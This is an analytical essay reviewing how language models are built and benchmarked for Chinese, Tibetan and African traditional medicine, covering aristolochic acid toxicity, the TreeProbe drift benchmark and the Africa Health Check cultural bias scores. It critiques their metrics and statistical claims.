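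The Belgian patients were arguably not receiving Chinese medicine, since they took the wrong plant, together with appetite suppressants, for a purpose no classical text describes. Evidence from Taiwan bears more directly on Chinese medicine because the patients there had ordinary prescriptions from licensed practitioners. Lai and colleagues (2010) used Taiwan's insurance records to compare people with and without urinary tract cancer. People with prescriptions for more than 200 grams of mu tong, a herb that often came from an *Aristolochia* species, had about twice the odds of the cancer. Ng and colleagues (2017) found the mutation signature in 78% of 98 liver cancers from Taiwan.

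Neither rhyme forbids these plants. The rhymes mostly cover combinations, whereas aristolochic acid is dangerous by itself. Practitioners also had little chance of noticing the harm, because the cancer may appear many years after the prescription, when neither patient nor physician connects the two. Researchers needed kidney biopsies, insurance records and DNA sequencing to establish the link.

Classical formulas use the name mu tong for a harmless climbing plant, *Akebia*, but in the twentieth century much of the mu tong sold in China was *Aristolochia manshuriensis*. China withdrew its approval of that plant in 2003. A language model trained on older records could recommend it by name, and a checker that tested only for the Eighteen Incompatibilities and Nineteen Antagonisms would give the prescription a perfect score. The checker by Chen and colleagues would catch it only if the plant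 is on their list of highly toxic herbs. The two published examples from that list are raw aconite and strychnine-containing seeds. Developers therefore need a second list, based on toxicology and organised by species, and must update it when regulators ban a plant.

### State textbooks or individual physicians

*Chinese Medicine in Early Communist China, 1945–63* (Kim Taylor, 2005) describes how the Chinese government commissioned national textbooks in the 1950s that turned many competing schools into one curriculum. Licensing examinations test that curriculum, and much of the models' training material comes from it, so a typical Chinese medicine model represents the state's version of the tradition. But many Chinese patients seek out famous physicians because their methods differ from the standard ones, and apprentices learn these methods by watching. Two teams have tried to train models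 on individual physicians instead.

Luo and colleagues trained one small model, Med-Shicheng, on the cases and writings of five celebrated physicians. Apprentices and students of each physician then rated answers from eight models without knowing which model had written each one. They gave Med-Shicheng the highest marks for similarity to two of the physicians, and nearly the highest for two others. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which the team also used as judges, rated it less favorably. Luo and colleagues think their ratings reflected ordinary textbook knowledge rather than what was distinctive about each physician.

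That may be right, but the apprentices could also have recognised Med-Shicheng by its style, since they said in interviews that it wrote like a traditional case record, while the general models were wordy. In a more objective test, the team asked the models to prescribe for patients in a clinical trial of a prescription by Gu Xiaohong, one of the five physicians and a co-author of the paper, and counted the herbs that matched hers. Med-Shicheng scored 37.0% and an untuned model of the same size scored 21.6%, so the training clearly helped a lot. But without that training, DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as Med-Shicheng (36.8%), and GPT-5 (38.4%), Qwen3-235B (39.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (44.5%) scored higher.

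The second project became known through a short article from 9 November 2026, *Splitting AI Knowledge and Experience Boosts TCM Prescribing*, in which Yesil (2026) said that training on medical textbooks makes a model worse at matching an expert's prescriptions. The underlying study is *DFGLM-TCM* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published in August in the journal *Chinese Medicine*. The team fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 5,000 outpatient records of one physician, Hu Kaiwen, and about 2,000 artificial cases based on those records. They then trained it further on 16,021 examples of general knowledge about Chinese medicine. Both versions wrote prescriptions for 454 new patients with lung nodules, and the team compared these with Hu's.

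| | Hu's cases only | General knowledge added |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Hu's prescriptions | 6.62 | 4.65 |
| Safety | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Speed | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Total | 8.95 | 7.52 |

The total includes points for speed, which don't measure similarity to an expert. Without them, similarity fell by about two points, a larger loss than in the headline figures. Most of the loss came from the item on how the herbs work together, the only one that human experts scored.

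The study doesn't show that general knowledge and individual expertise conflict, because the general examples came last and outnumbered the cases by more than two to one. The drop may simply be catastrophic forgetting, in which case 16,000 examples about another subject would have had a similar effect. Zhong and colleagues could test this by mixing the two sets from the start or teaching the general knowledge first. Yesil also concludes that keeping the two apart makes decision support "far safer", but the two versions had the same safety score.

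Hu is one of the paper's authors, and the score measures how closely a model imitates him. Zhong and colleagues state that it does not measure efficacy. Almost half of the 454 patients had lung nodules in a category that radiologists consider almost certainly benign, so they would usually do well on any prescription or none. About 30% had nodules in the suspicious category, which may need further scans or a biopsy. The two safety items cover only forbidden combinations and toxic herbs. A model could therefore get full marks for safety by giving a patient with early lung cancer the 24 herbs Hu would have chosen, even if it never mentioned a biopsy.

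A developer has to decide whose medicine a model should represent, and users should know which was chosen. A student preparing for the licensing examination needs the textbook version, while an apprentice may want to know what Hu would do and why. Combining sources without labels makes errors harder to trace, and the volume of Chinese material can lead models to replace Tibetan concepts with Chinese ones. Every version should include the same warnings about aristolochic acid and suspicious nodules, because the danger to the patient doesn't change.

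## Tibetan medicine: how models substitute other medical systems

Tibetan medicine is much smaller than Chinese medicine. Tibet's 51 Tibetan medical institutions handle 3.34 million patient visits a year, according to China Daily's *Traditional Tibetan medicine aims to tackle global hypoxia and altitude sickness* (2026). Language models have probably been trained on much less text about Tibetan medicine than about Chinese medicine. They may fill the gap with something more common in their training data, such as a Chinese herbal formula or a biomedical diagnosis. This error is external drift, which means answering a question from one medical tradition with the concepts or treatments of another.

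*TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the first benchmark designed to measure external drift in Tibetan medicine. The paper concludes that all six models tested drift systematically. Its main drift score doesn't support that conclusion, but two follow-up experiments support a narrower one.

### Wind, bile and phlegm

*The transnational Sowa Rigpa industry in Asia* (Kloos, Madhavan et al., 2020) describes Tibetan medicine, or Sowa Rigpa ("the science of healing"), as a family of regional traditions in Tibet, Mongolia, Bhutan and the Himalayas. All are based on one treatise, the *Four Tantras*. According to *Unbalanced Flows in the Subtle Body* (Samuel, 2019), scholars now generally attribute it to the physician Yuthog Yonten Gonpo and date it to the late twelfth century.

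The treatise explains illness by three processes called *nyes pa*: *rlung* (wind), *mkhris pa* (bile) and *bad kan* (phlegm). Wind governs breathing, movement, speech and thought. Grief, overwork, cold wind and poor food can disturb it, which may cause dizziness, constipation, a weak memory or a skin complaint. *Tibetan 'wind' and 'wind' illnesses* (Yoeli-Tlalim, 2010) explains that a physician who traces such different symptoms to excess wind could in principle treat them all the same way. The physician questions the patient, looks at the tongue and urine, and feels the pulse at three places near each wrist. Treatment starts with diet and habits, and moves on to drugs and external therapies, such as massage, if the illness is more severe.

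The usual English translation of *nyes pa*, "humours", is a small example of external drift. The Tibetan word literally means "fault" or "trouble". Samuel advises against "humours" because it suggests the four humours of old European medicine, which had to balance one another, whereas each *nyes pa* is a process that can become excessive and do damage.

One of Samuel's examples comes from the anthropologist Craig Janes, who described a consultation in Tibet around 1990. The patient, a 54-year-old official called Dawa, had constant headaches, dizziness, bad sleep and a heart that seemed to swing wildly in her chest. Her doctor diagnosed *snying rlung*, a disorder of the wind at the heart, and told her it would continue as long as she kept working. A biomedical doctor might have diagnosed an anxiety disorder, and a practitioner of Chinese medicine a deficiency of heart blood. Either might have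 helped her, but she would have lost the chance of a long rest in hospital. Janes suggests that Tibetan doctors were using wind diagnoses to get this rest for patients under political and personal strain.

### How the team built the questions

The *Four Tantras* arranges medicine as a tree with three roots: how the body works and falls ill, diagnosis, and treatment. TreeProbe has 4,719 questions in Tibetan under these roots. Of these, 3,289 are multiple-choice with four options, and 1,430 require a written answer.

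Eight native Tibetan speakers with degrees in Tibetan medicine first turned the treatise into structured records, one for each disease. Each record holds the source passage, the exact words used as evidence, a disease code, and 17 fields such as cause, pulse, urine, diet and medication. The annotators left a field empty if the passage did not cover it. Three licensed Tibetan physicians checked the records against the evidence and kept 467 of 506.

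Fixed rules then determined which fields each question gives and which it asks for. A question about diagnosis always gives the main complaint, tongue, urine, pulse and state of the *nyes pa*, and asks for the disease. Each of the other fields, such as when the illness began, has a 50% chance of appearing, so that models can't exploit a template. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 drafted each question and its correct answer from these fields alone, and the annotators corrected the facts and the Tibetan in the drafts.

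Human experts wrote the three wrong options. The last column below is an invented illustration based on Dawa's case.

| Option | Author | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to Tibetan medicine | GPT-5.4, corrected by annotators | Disorder of the wind at the heart |
| Wrong within Tibetan medicine | A Tibetan medicine expert | Phlegm disorder |
| Chinese medicine | Three licensed physicians of Chinese medicine | Deficiency of heart blood |
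| Biomedical | Three licensed biomedical physicians | Anxiety disorder |

The Tibetan expert saw the correct answer and wrote a wrong one close to it. The physicians from the other medical systems worked without seeing the correct answer. They read a short case description in Chinese, from which a Tibetan expert had removed all specifically Tibetan terms, and gave the answer they thought most likely. The external options are therefore answers such doctors would give, which makes them a much better test of drift than options invented by someone outside those systems.

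Finally, a panel of three Tibetan physicians, one physician of Chinese medicine and one biomedical physician picked the right answer and labelled the wrong ones without seeing the intended labels. A question was kept only if at least four of the five agreed, so it could be included even if one of the Tibetan physicians objected. The procedure also removes questions that divide experts, so TreeProbe covers the more settled parts of the tradition.

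### Fluent Tibetan, weak medicine

Zhang and colleagues tested the models with no examples and then with one worked example for each type of question. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Average, no example | Average, one example | Naming the disease, no example | Choosing the diet, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 60.55% | 64.27% | 39.43% | 57.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.89% | 65.90% | 50.29% | 49.18% |
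| GPT-5.4 | 58.10% | 65.47% | 31.43% | 61.43% |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.11% | 57.47% | 43.14% | 32.24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.50% | 43.98% | 35.14% | 15.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.61% | 45.22% | 40.71% | 29.83% |

After the same rough correction for guessing used for AyurParam, the best model's score without an example was about 47%. The models did best on lifestyle questions, scoring from 62% to 91%. Advice to rest and keep warm is common to many traditions, so a model could answer many of these questions correctly without having learned any Tibetan medicine.

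A low score can also mean that a model misunderstood the question. GPT-5.4's score on external therapies rose from 47% to 76% after it was given a single example, which can hardly have taught it the subject. Weak Tibetan may also lower scores. *TLUE* (2025), a general test of Tibetan, found that most models performed poorly and that some scored below random guessing on certain tasks.

Most of the models wrote their answers in good Tibetan, but the medical content was poor. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 to 1, giving 0.83 to 0.89 for language but mostly 0.20 to 0.50 for accuracy, usefulness, fidelity and completeness. Claude was the exception because its Tibetan was weaker too. A Tibetan speaker who judges a chatbot by how well it writes would therefore trust its medical answers too much.

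### What the drift score measures

To measure drift, Zhang and colleagues sorted the wrong multiple-choice answers by type. Let *T* be the number of errors within Tibetan medicine, *C* the number of Chinese-medicine answers and *B* the number of biomedical answers. The two scores are:

- external drift = log[(*C* + *B* + 0.5) / (*T* + 0.5)]
- direction = log[(*B* + 0.5) / (*C* + 0.5)]

The added 0.5 keeps the formulas working when a count is zero. The team reads any drift score above zero as drift towards outside systems. The direction score is positive when the lean is towards biomedicine and negative when it is towards Chinese medicine.

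Suppose a model gets 80 of 200 questions wrong, and 30 of its wrong answers are Tibetan, 30 are Chinese and 20 are biomedical. Its drift score is ln(50.5/30.5) = 0.50 and its direction score is ln(20.5/30.5) = −0.40. The team would interpret these scores as drift, mostly towards Chinese medicine.

But every question has two external wrong options and only one Tibetan wrong option. A model that chose among the wrong options at random would make twice as many external errors as Tibetan errors, giving a drift score of about ln 2, or 0.69. The invented model made 50 external errors, slightly fewer than the 53 expected from random choice. Its score is above zero only because there are more external wrong options.

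The reported drift scores run from about 0.48 to 0.91, with Claude the highest. What they mean depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper never states:

| Base | Score if errors are random | External share of errors at 0.48 | External share of errors at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (*e*) | 0.69 | 62% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 58% | 65% |

If errors were random, 67% of them would be external. If the paper used base-10 logarithms, all six models would exceed that share and the paper's conclusion would stand. The natural logarithm is much more likely, because it is the usual choice for log-odds and the default in most programming languages, but confirming this would require the team's code.

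With natural logarithms, the lowest-scoring model made fewer external errors than random choice would produce, and Claude made somewhat more. Of Claude's roughly 1,940 errors, about 1,380 would be external, compared with 1,290 if it had chosen at random. The excess is too large to be due to chance, but it is only about 90 questions. The paper attributes Claude's low accuracy to "systematic biomedical reframing", but Claude's scores imply that about 39% of its errors were biomedical, 33% Chinese and 29% Tibetan, which is fairly close to equal thirds.

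Random choice isn't a perfect baseline either. The Tibetan option may be the most tempting of the three wrong options, since its author saw the right answer and aimed for something close. A model that picked external options two thirds of the time might then still be drifting. The team could get a better baseline by giving the questions to first-year students of Tibetan medicine, or remove the imbalance by adding a second Tibetan wrong option to every question.

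The direction score doesn't have this problem, because each question has one Chinese and one biomedical option, so random errors give a score of zero. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored −0.52, or about 1.7 Chinese-medicine errors for every biomedical one. Claude scored +0.17, or about 1.2 biomedical errors for every Chinese-medicine one. GPT-5.4 also leaned towards biomedicine, DeepSeek and Gemini leaned towards Chinese medicine, and Qwen was near zero. One kind of option may draw more errors from every model, but all six answered the same questions, so their scores can still be compared.

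Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences partly to training data, though they did not examine that data. The developer's nationality is a poor guide to which medical system a model leans towards, since Google's Gemini leans towards Chinese medicine and Alibaba's Qwen does not.

DeepSeek's score on diet is another sign that some errors are not random. It answered 77 of the 491 questions correctly, while random guessing would have got about 123, so something about the wrong options made DeepSeek more likely to choose them. The paper doesn't sort the diet errors by type, but it reports that errors on treatment questions in general tended towards Chinese medicine.

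### Two experiments on questions the models had answered correctly

A model that doesn't know the Tibetan answer has to choose something else, so errors alone don't show whether it prefers another system or simply doesn't know the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore returned to treatment questions that each model had already answered correctly. They kept only those for which experts in all three systems agreed that the treatments were comparable.

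In the first experiment, the models chose among the correct Tibetan, Chinese and biomedical treatments for the same disease. Four of the models chose the Tibetan treatment 72 to 85% of the time, while Claude chose it 58% of the time and DeepSeek 50%. DeepSeek's share fell to 44% when it was shown an example.

The team argues that the share should be close to 100%, but some of the original correct answers must have been lucky guesses. DeepSeek got about 44% of the treatment questions right, which suggests that it knew about 26% and guessed the rest. If it guessed again on the questions it had guessed, it would keep the Tibetan answer about 72% of the time. The same calculation gives 71% for Claude and 82 to 91% for the other four models. This estimate is rough because the experiment used only some of the treatment questions, but DeepSeek and Claude kept the Tibetan answer much less often than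 lucky guesses would explain. The shortfall is smaller for the other four.

The wording of the prompt may explain some of the remaining substitution. The published instruction for multiple-choice questions asks for "the most appropriate answer" and doesn't mention Tibetan medicine, so a model has to infer the medical system from the language and terms of the question. People in Tibet often use Tibetan medicine alongside conventional medicine, as Ng notes in *Tibetan medicine remains part of healthcare in the high-altitude region, in photos*, so a correct biomedical treatment might well be appropriate for them. Adding "according to the *Four Tantras*" to the prompt would show how much of the substitution comes from an inability to stay within the tradition.

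The second experiment addresses part of this objection. The team replaced the external option that each model favoured with a wrong answer from the same system. A model that had treated both systems as acceptable should now reject the wrong answer. Five of the six mostly did, choosing it less than 12% of the time. DeepSeek chose the wrong Chinese-medicine answer in 40.5% of cases and the right Tibetan answer in only 24.0%. Random choice among the three options would have given 33% for each, so lucky guesses in the original test can't explain this result. A patient who followed the wrong Chinese-medicine answer would receive a treatment that neither tradition recommends for the disease.

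This is the paper's strongest evidence of drift, but it is puzzling. DeepSeek chose the Chinese option 26.7% of the time when that option was a correct Chinese treatment and 40.5% of the time when it was an incorrect one. A preference for Chinese medicine doesn't explain why DeepSeek chose the incorrect treatments more often. These came from the wrong options in the main test, and some may have looked more Tibetan than the correct Chinese treatments did. The two experiments may also have used different questions. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many questions either experiment included, so readers can't calculate how much chance could have affected the figures.

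### GPT-5.4 as author, examiner and candidate

GPT-5.4 drafted TreeProbe's questions and correct answers, marked the written responses against those answers, and was one of the six models tested. When the models were given one example, it scored highest on the written answers, at 0.55. Language models tend to rate text like their own highly, which may have raised its score. But Gemini scored highest without an example, at 0.47, so any such bias did not always put GPT-5.4 first.

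To prevent a similar bias, the team did not use GPT-5.4 for the wrong options. As a result, only the correct answer was first written by a machine, and a model might recognise it by its style. The annotators edited the wording, and the team discarded questions whose length or tone revealed the answer. GPT-5.4 ranked only third on the multiple-choice questions when given no example, so it probably gained little from any remaining stylistic cues.

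Three Tibetan medicine experts scored 882 of the written answers to check the marking. The paper measures agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For fidelity, kappa was 0.37 between pairs of experts and 0.29 between GPT-5.4 and the experts' consensus. This comparison favours GPT-5.4, because a consensus smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than one expert.

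Even a kappa of 0.37 is only modest agreement. If trained physicians using the same scoring guide differ this much over whether an answer is faithful, a small difference between two models' fidelity scores means very little. The experts agreed least about language, with a kappa of 0.21, although kappa can be low when nearly all the marks are high. The wide gap between fluent language and weak content is more believable than any ranking of the models.

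### One canon and one national standard

TreeProbe takes its medical content only from the *Four Tantras*. This makes each answer easy to trace, but physicians today also draw on other sources. Samuel writes that much of the treatise is rarely used in clinics and often matters more for its concepts than for its prescriptions. The treatise also has more than one hundred commentaries, according to *A quantitative comparative analysis of the Four Medical Tantras of Tibetan medicine*.

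Dawa's diagnosis shows the difficulty. The *Four Tantras* describes the wind at the heart, but *snying rlung* became a widely recognised disorder only in later centuries and is now a common diagnosis. The physicians who checked TreeProbe's records discarded diseases for which they found too little evidence in the treatise, so a test built this way could leave out a disorder that doctors diagnose every week. It could also mark a model wrong for recommending the treatment a modern Tibetan hospital would give. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that practice varies between regions and lineages, and suggest adding other texts.

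The disease codes come from a Chinese national standard that took effect in April 2026. According to the Xinhua report *千年藏医药智慧走出高原走向世界* (刘 and 旦增尼玛曲珠, 2026), it is China's first such standard for the medicine of an ethnic minority, and the Tibetan medicine hospital of the Tibet Autonomous Region helped draft it. Tibetan physicians thus had a say in the categories. Physicians in Bhutan, Mongolia and India work from the same treatise but don't have to follow a Chinese standard, and TreeProbe can't show whether they would accept its answers.

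### When one traditional medicine displaces another

Researchers usually attribute cultural bias in medical models to Western training data, as Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *Africa Health Check*, a study of African herbal medicine. DeepSeek, however, replaced Tibetan medicine with another Asian tradition. A developer who checked a Tibetan chatbot's answers only for biomedical terms would miss this substitution.

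A model can easily substitute Chinese medicine for Tibetan medicine because the two traditions share many ingredients. *A comparative study on shared-use medicines in Tibetan and Chinese medicine* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) identified 136 medicines that both use. Only 14% had a similar purpose in both, while 49% had different purposes and the rest overlapped in part. For example, physicians in both traditions give nutmeg for stomach pain, but Tibetan physicians also give it for heart disease and anxiety. A model trained mostly on Chinese sources will identify nutmeg as an ingredient but may give the wrong use for it, and the answer will look plausible to a reader who knows only that Tibetan physicians prescribe nutmeg.

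China's 2016 law on traditional Chinese medicine uses that name for the medicine of all the country's ethnic groups, according to China Justice Observer's *Traditional Chinese Medicine Law of China (2016)* (2016). A model trained on official documents could therefore learn that Tibetan medicine is a kind of Chinese medicine, which is correct as a legal classification but misleading about Tibetan medical theory. Nobody has tested whether such documents contribute to drift.

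The law has also helped Tibetan medicine, since state support can sustain a tradition even while classifying it under a larger one. Kloos and colleagues describe how Mao's reforms and the Cultural Revolution badly damaged Tibetan medicine, and how later governments paid for hospitals, colleges and factories. By 2017, China accounted for almost 98% of the $677.5 million in Sowa Rigpa drug sales they counted across four countries.

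TreeProbe can't detect drift towards Ayurveda, because it has no Ayurvedic options. The three *nyes pa* (wind, bile and phlegm) correspond to the three doshas of Ayurveda, and a model trained mainly on English text may well have learned more about the doshas. An answer that confused the two could be even harder to notice than one that substituted Chinese medicine.

A model that never substituted another medical system could still give dangerous advice. Zhao and colleagues' list of shared medicines includes *Aristolochia debilis*, which Tibetan sources recommend for diseases of the blood and liver. Plants in this genus destroyed the kidneys of patients at the Brussels slimming clinic. Zhang and colleagues removed questions that readers might mistake for usable medical advice and warn against using the scores as evidence that a model is fit for patients. TreeProbe measures fidelity to the *Four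 Tantras* and contains no data on whether the treatments are safe or effective.

A model built for Tibetan would help distinguish drift from poor command of the language. *China's first Tibetan-language LLM DeepZang upgraded for applications including grassroots governance* (Global Times, 2026) describes DeepZang as the first such model in China. It is meant partly for healthcare but was not among the six models tested. If it reads Tibetan well and still chooses Chinese treatments as often as DeepSeek did, weak Tibetan can't be the main cause of those choices. Its developers would need Tibetan physicians to check its medical answers. Physicians of Chinese medicine are easier to find, but they might approve substitutions that a Tibetan physician would reject, since colleagues with the same training wrote TreeProbe's Chinese-medicine options.

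## African herbal medicine: when a biomedical answer is counted as bias

A model that answers a question about a Tibetan treatise with a biomedical drug has got the treatise wrong. In *Africa Health Check*, Nimo and colleagues make a bolder claim when they treat a model's preference for a drug over an African herbal remedy as cultural bias, on the assumption that the two treatments work equally well. If the herb works less well, a model that prefers the drug gives better advice.

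### How the team chose remedies and wrote questions

The Georgia Tech researchers searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for English-language studies of African traditional medicine from 2020 to 2024. They say they kept a remedy only if peer-reviewed literature showed it was about as effective and safe as an established drug. This left more than 100 remedies from ten countries, in over 130 country–remedy pairs. Each record gives the plant's botanical name, the part people use and the condition it treats. For example, Ugandans use the leaves and roots of bitter leaf for fever and malaria, and Ghanaians use hoary basil for "respiratory issues".

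The search left out papers in French and Portuguese, as Nimo and colleagues acknowledge, and remedies that nobody has written up. GPT-4o wrote the test questions, and the paper's first author checked them. The paper reports no validation by practitioners or community members.

Each multiple-choice question offers two herbs and two drugs. In the published example, about a 25-year-old man with malaria in Cameroon, the right answer is *Spilanthes oleracea*. The other herb is *Chamaerops humilis*, a dwarf palm that Moroccans use for digestive disorders. The drugs are chloroquine, for malaria, and metformin, for diabetes. The models answered every question in three versions:

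- **No context:** the model sees only the four names and an instruction to choose the most appropriate one.
- **Full context:** the question describes the patient and asks which commonly used "traditional medicinal herbal plant" is most appropriate.
- **Misleading context:** the question is the same, but every option has a distracting note, such as that Europeans have used chloroquine in folk medicine for centuries.

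The full-context question asks for a plant, so a drug is a wrong answer. Choosing the drug would be external drift, but a model can avoid that mistake just by reading the question, even if it has never encountered the plants.

### Did the models know which herb?

Nimo and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all fine-tuned for medicine. With full context, the share of answers that named the right herb rose by 10 to 28 percentage points. They conclude that the added information helps models identify the appropriate remedy.

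For BioMistral-7B, however, right answers rose from 26.4% to 49.5%, and choices of the wrong herb rose almost as much, from 25.8% to 48.7%. Of the herbal answers it gave with full context, 49.5 / (49.5 + 48.7) = 50.4% were right, about the same as choosing between the two herbs at random.

The table shows this calculation for all five models. The last column estimates the share of remedies for which each model gets the answer right without guessing. The correction for guessing is the same as for AyurParam, but with two options instead of four.

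| Model | Chose either herb, no context | Chose either herb, full context | Right herb among herbal answers, no context | Right herb among herbal answers, full context | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 52.2% | 98.2% | 50.6% | 50.4% | 1% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 53.8% | 85.0% | 49.3% | 56.4% | 13% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 78.5% | 86.1% | 49.8% | 56.8% | 14% |
| UltraMedicalLLM-8B | 55.9% | 85.0% | 48.7% | 56.4% | 13% |
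| UltraMedicalLLM-70B | 48.9% | 90.2% | 50.3% | 58.1% | 16% |

The no-context column is close to 50%, as expected, because neither herb is more appropriate without a patient. Full context made every model choose herbs more often but did little to help them choose the right one. Nimo and colleagues partly recognise this when they warn that a model may settle on any herbal answer once the question mentions traditional medicine.

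Even the scores of 56 to 58% may be due to chance. The paper doesn't state how many questions the models answered. If there was one question per pair, a model gave about 110 herbal answers, and the margin of error is about nine points either way. Some reported percentages are as small as 0.1%, which suggests at least a thousand answers, but several questions about the same plant provide less evidence than the same number of questions about different plants.

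The scores could also be too low, because the "wrong" herb may sometimes be a legitimate choice. Dozens of African plants are reputed to treat malaria, and the paper doesn't explain how the team made sure the second herb was not one of them.

One row of the table is probably wrong, most likely because someone copied another row over it. OpenBioLLM-8B and UltraMedicalLLM-8B have identical figures for all four options with full context (47.9%, 12.3%, 37.1% and 2.7%), although their results differ in the other two versions. Nimo and colleagues also published the study at a second conference with the same duplicate, and the online record of the original paper shows no correction.

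All five models chose the right herb more often when given the misleading notes, which were supposed to leave accuracy unchanged or lower it a little. OpenBioLLM-70B's accuracy rose from 48.9% to 59.2%. The researchers attribute this to superficial cultural cues. A simpler explanation is that the published example of the version with misleading notes also includes the instruction to "choose the aligned traditional remedy", which repeats the request for a herb. OpenBioLLM-70B's choices of either herb rose from 86.1% to 97.9%. That increase alone would have raised its accuracy from 48.9% to 55.6%, about two thirds of the gain.

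Tech Square ATL's *When Western-Trained AI Meets African Healthcare*, a profile of Nimo, reports the best-known claim about the study, that models given little context tended to default to Western treatments. That claim comes from a different task, and the no-context multiple-choice results also don't support it. On those questions, four of the five models chose herbs slightly or much more often than drugs, and OpenBioLLM-70B did so 79% of the time.

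### The Cultural Bias Score

In this second task, a prompt describes a patient in an African setting and leaves the treatment blank. The researchers don't ask the model to write anything. They calculate how probable it finds each of two ways to fill the blank, a herb and a drug, and count how often the drug wins:

Cultural Bias Score = (prompts where the drug's average log probability is at least as high as the herb's) / (all prompts)

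The average is over the tokens in each name. Suppose the drug's name has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.8 and 0.9. Their natural logarithms are −3.91, −0.22 and −0.11, which average −1.41. The herb's name has five tokens, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, whose logarithms average −1.88. The drug's average is higher, so this prompt counts as 1. If the drug has the higher average on four prompts out of five, the score is 0.8.

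The score records only which treatment the model rates as more likely. A model that gave the drug a slightly higher probability on every prompt would score 1.0, the same as a model that gave herbs almost no probability.

The team ran this task on the three smaller models. Without examples in the prompt, BioMistral-7B scored about 0.73 and the other two about 0.80. Adding a few worked examples lowered the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.20. Giving the model a role lowered BioMistral's score to about 0.63 but left UltraMedical's very high. The paper calls this last method "instruction tuning", but it appears to have changed only the prompt.

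Nimo and colleagues treat scores above 0.7 as a strong preference for drugs and scores near 0.6 as more balanced, but they give no reason for these thresholds. If the treatments were equally good, a model with no preference would score 0.5.

### The attribution score

The team's own measure, Cultural Bias Attribution, is meant to show whether a preference comes from the prompt or from the model's training. Using a technique called integrated gradients, the software changes a version of the prompt with no cultural information into the full prompt in small steps. At each step it calculates how strongly each word affects the probability of the drug or the herb, and at the end it adds up these effects. The score is the share of prompts in which the words, in total, contribute at least as much to the drug as to the herb.

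By this definition, a high attribution score means that details such as the patient's country usually help the drug more than the herb. The researchers, however, take any score above 0.6 as a sign that the prompt is influencing the model, and they interpret a high attribution score with a lower bias score as successful adaptation towards local remedies. According to their formula, the cultural details in such a case would push the model towards the drug. A prompt that strongly favoured herbs would score near zero, which they would interpret as little influence.

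The study therefore doesn't establish where the preference comes from. A simpler, more direct check would be to remove the country from each prompt and see whether the herb becomes less probable relative to the drug.

### Rare plant names

A model might also choose the drug because of how its name is written. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that a model can reject a correct answer because people usually word it differently. When asked what to use to submerge oneself in water, a model may give "whirlpool bath" a low probability because most of the probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't among the options.

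African plants are especially prone to this problem. Bitter leaf, for example, is also called *Vernonia amygdalina*, *Gymnanthemum amygdalinum*, *ewuro* in Yoruba and *onugbu* in Igbo. A model that strongly associated the plant with malaria would split the plant's probability among these names, whereas chloroquine has one dominant name. A rare or new drug would have some of the same disadvantage, although nobody would call that cultural bias.

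Holtzman and colleagues propose comparing an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral phrase. Suppose chloroquine has a probability of 2% after the neutral phrase "the treatment is" and 4% after a description of a Cameroonian with malaria, while a herb's probability rises from 0.0001% to 0.001%. The drug is still far more probable, but the description doubles its probability and increases the herb's tenfold. Under the Cultural Bias Score, this would probably count as a preference for the drug, but the herb would have the higher corrected score.

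The correction often makes a large difference. On a set of school science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.8% with averaged log probabilities, the method Nimo's team used, and 58.0% with the correction. But on another test, which asks for the best continuation of a text, the correction lowered the score from 77.2% to 53.5%.

Averaging over tokens can also favour the herb. In the example of the bias score, suppose the first token made the rest of the plant's name predictable, so that each of the other four tokens had a probability of 0.99. The herb's average would rise to −1.39, narrowly above the drug's, although its first token was still twenty times less probable than the drug's. So rare names distort the score, but not always in the same direction. The team could measure the distortion by pairing each herb with a drug whose name is equally rare and has the same number of tokens.

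Nimo and colleagues could reply that plant names are rare in the training data because the data is mostly Western, so their rarity is part of the bias. The result is the same for the user, but the cause matters to a developer. If a model can already answer questions about a plant under another name, a list of synonyms would help more than new medical training.

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that how well a model recognises a name depends on more than the name's frequency. They tested models on Arab and Western names, foods and places in parallel Arabic and English texts. In Arabic, Llama-3.3-70B identified 80.7% of Arab places and 95.6% of Western ones. In English, the figures were 98.6% and 99.9%. Models struggled with both very rare and very common names, the latter partly because many Arabic place names are also ordinary words. "Bitter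 leaf" is also made up of ordinary words, but nobody has tested whether that affects its score.

### Are the treatments equally effective?

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Cultural Bias Score and applied it to Arabic prompts that only an Arab answer would fit. If a prompt describes someone praying in a place where the recitation of the Quran moved them, a model that assigns a higher probability to "church" than to "mosque" has made a mistake. Answering with a drug for a patient with malaria is not a mistake in this sense. For prompts that don't point to one culture, Naous and colleagues consider the right default "more nuanced" and dependent on the user.

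Counting a preference for the drug as bias assumes that each herb is as good as the drug. Nimo and colleagues concede that this assumption "may not hold in every scenario". The evidence suggests that it is false for at least some of the remedies, and probably for many.

The dataset lists bitter leaf as a treatment for malaria, but parasites often returned in the trials that Angupale and colleagues reviewed. They found clinical studies for few of the plants used against malaria in Uganda, so five years of English-language papers probably don't contain good evidence that more than 100 African remedies match standard drugs.

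The team's checklist for including a study requires much less evidence than the promised equivalence would need. A study had to describe the plant part, preparation and dose, and meet a minimum standard of design that the checklist doesn't define. Safety data and a control group were optional, and the checklist has no item on whether the herb was compared with a drug. Some of the conditions are also too broad for such a comparison. "Respiratory issues" could mean a cold, asthma or pneumonia, which doctors treat differently.

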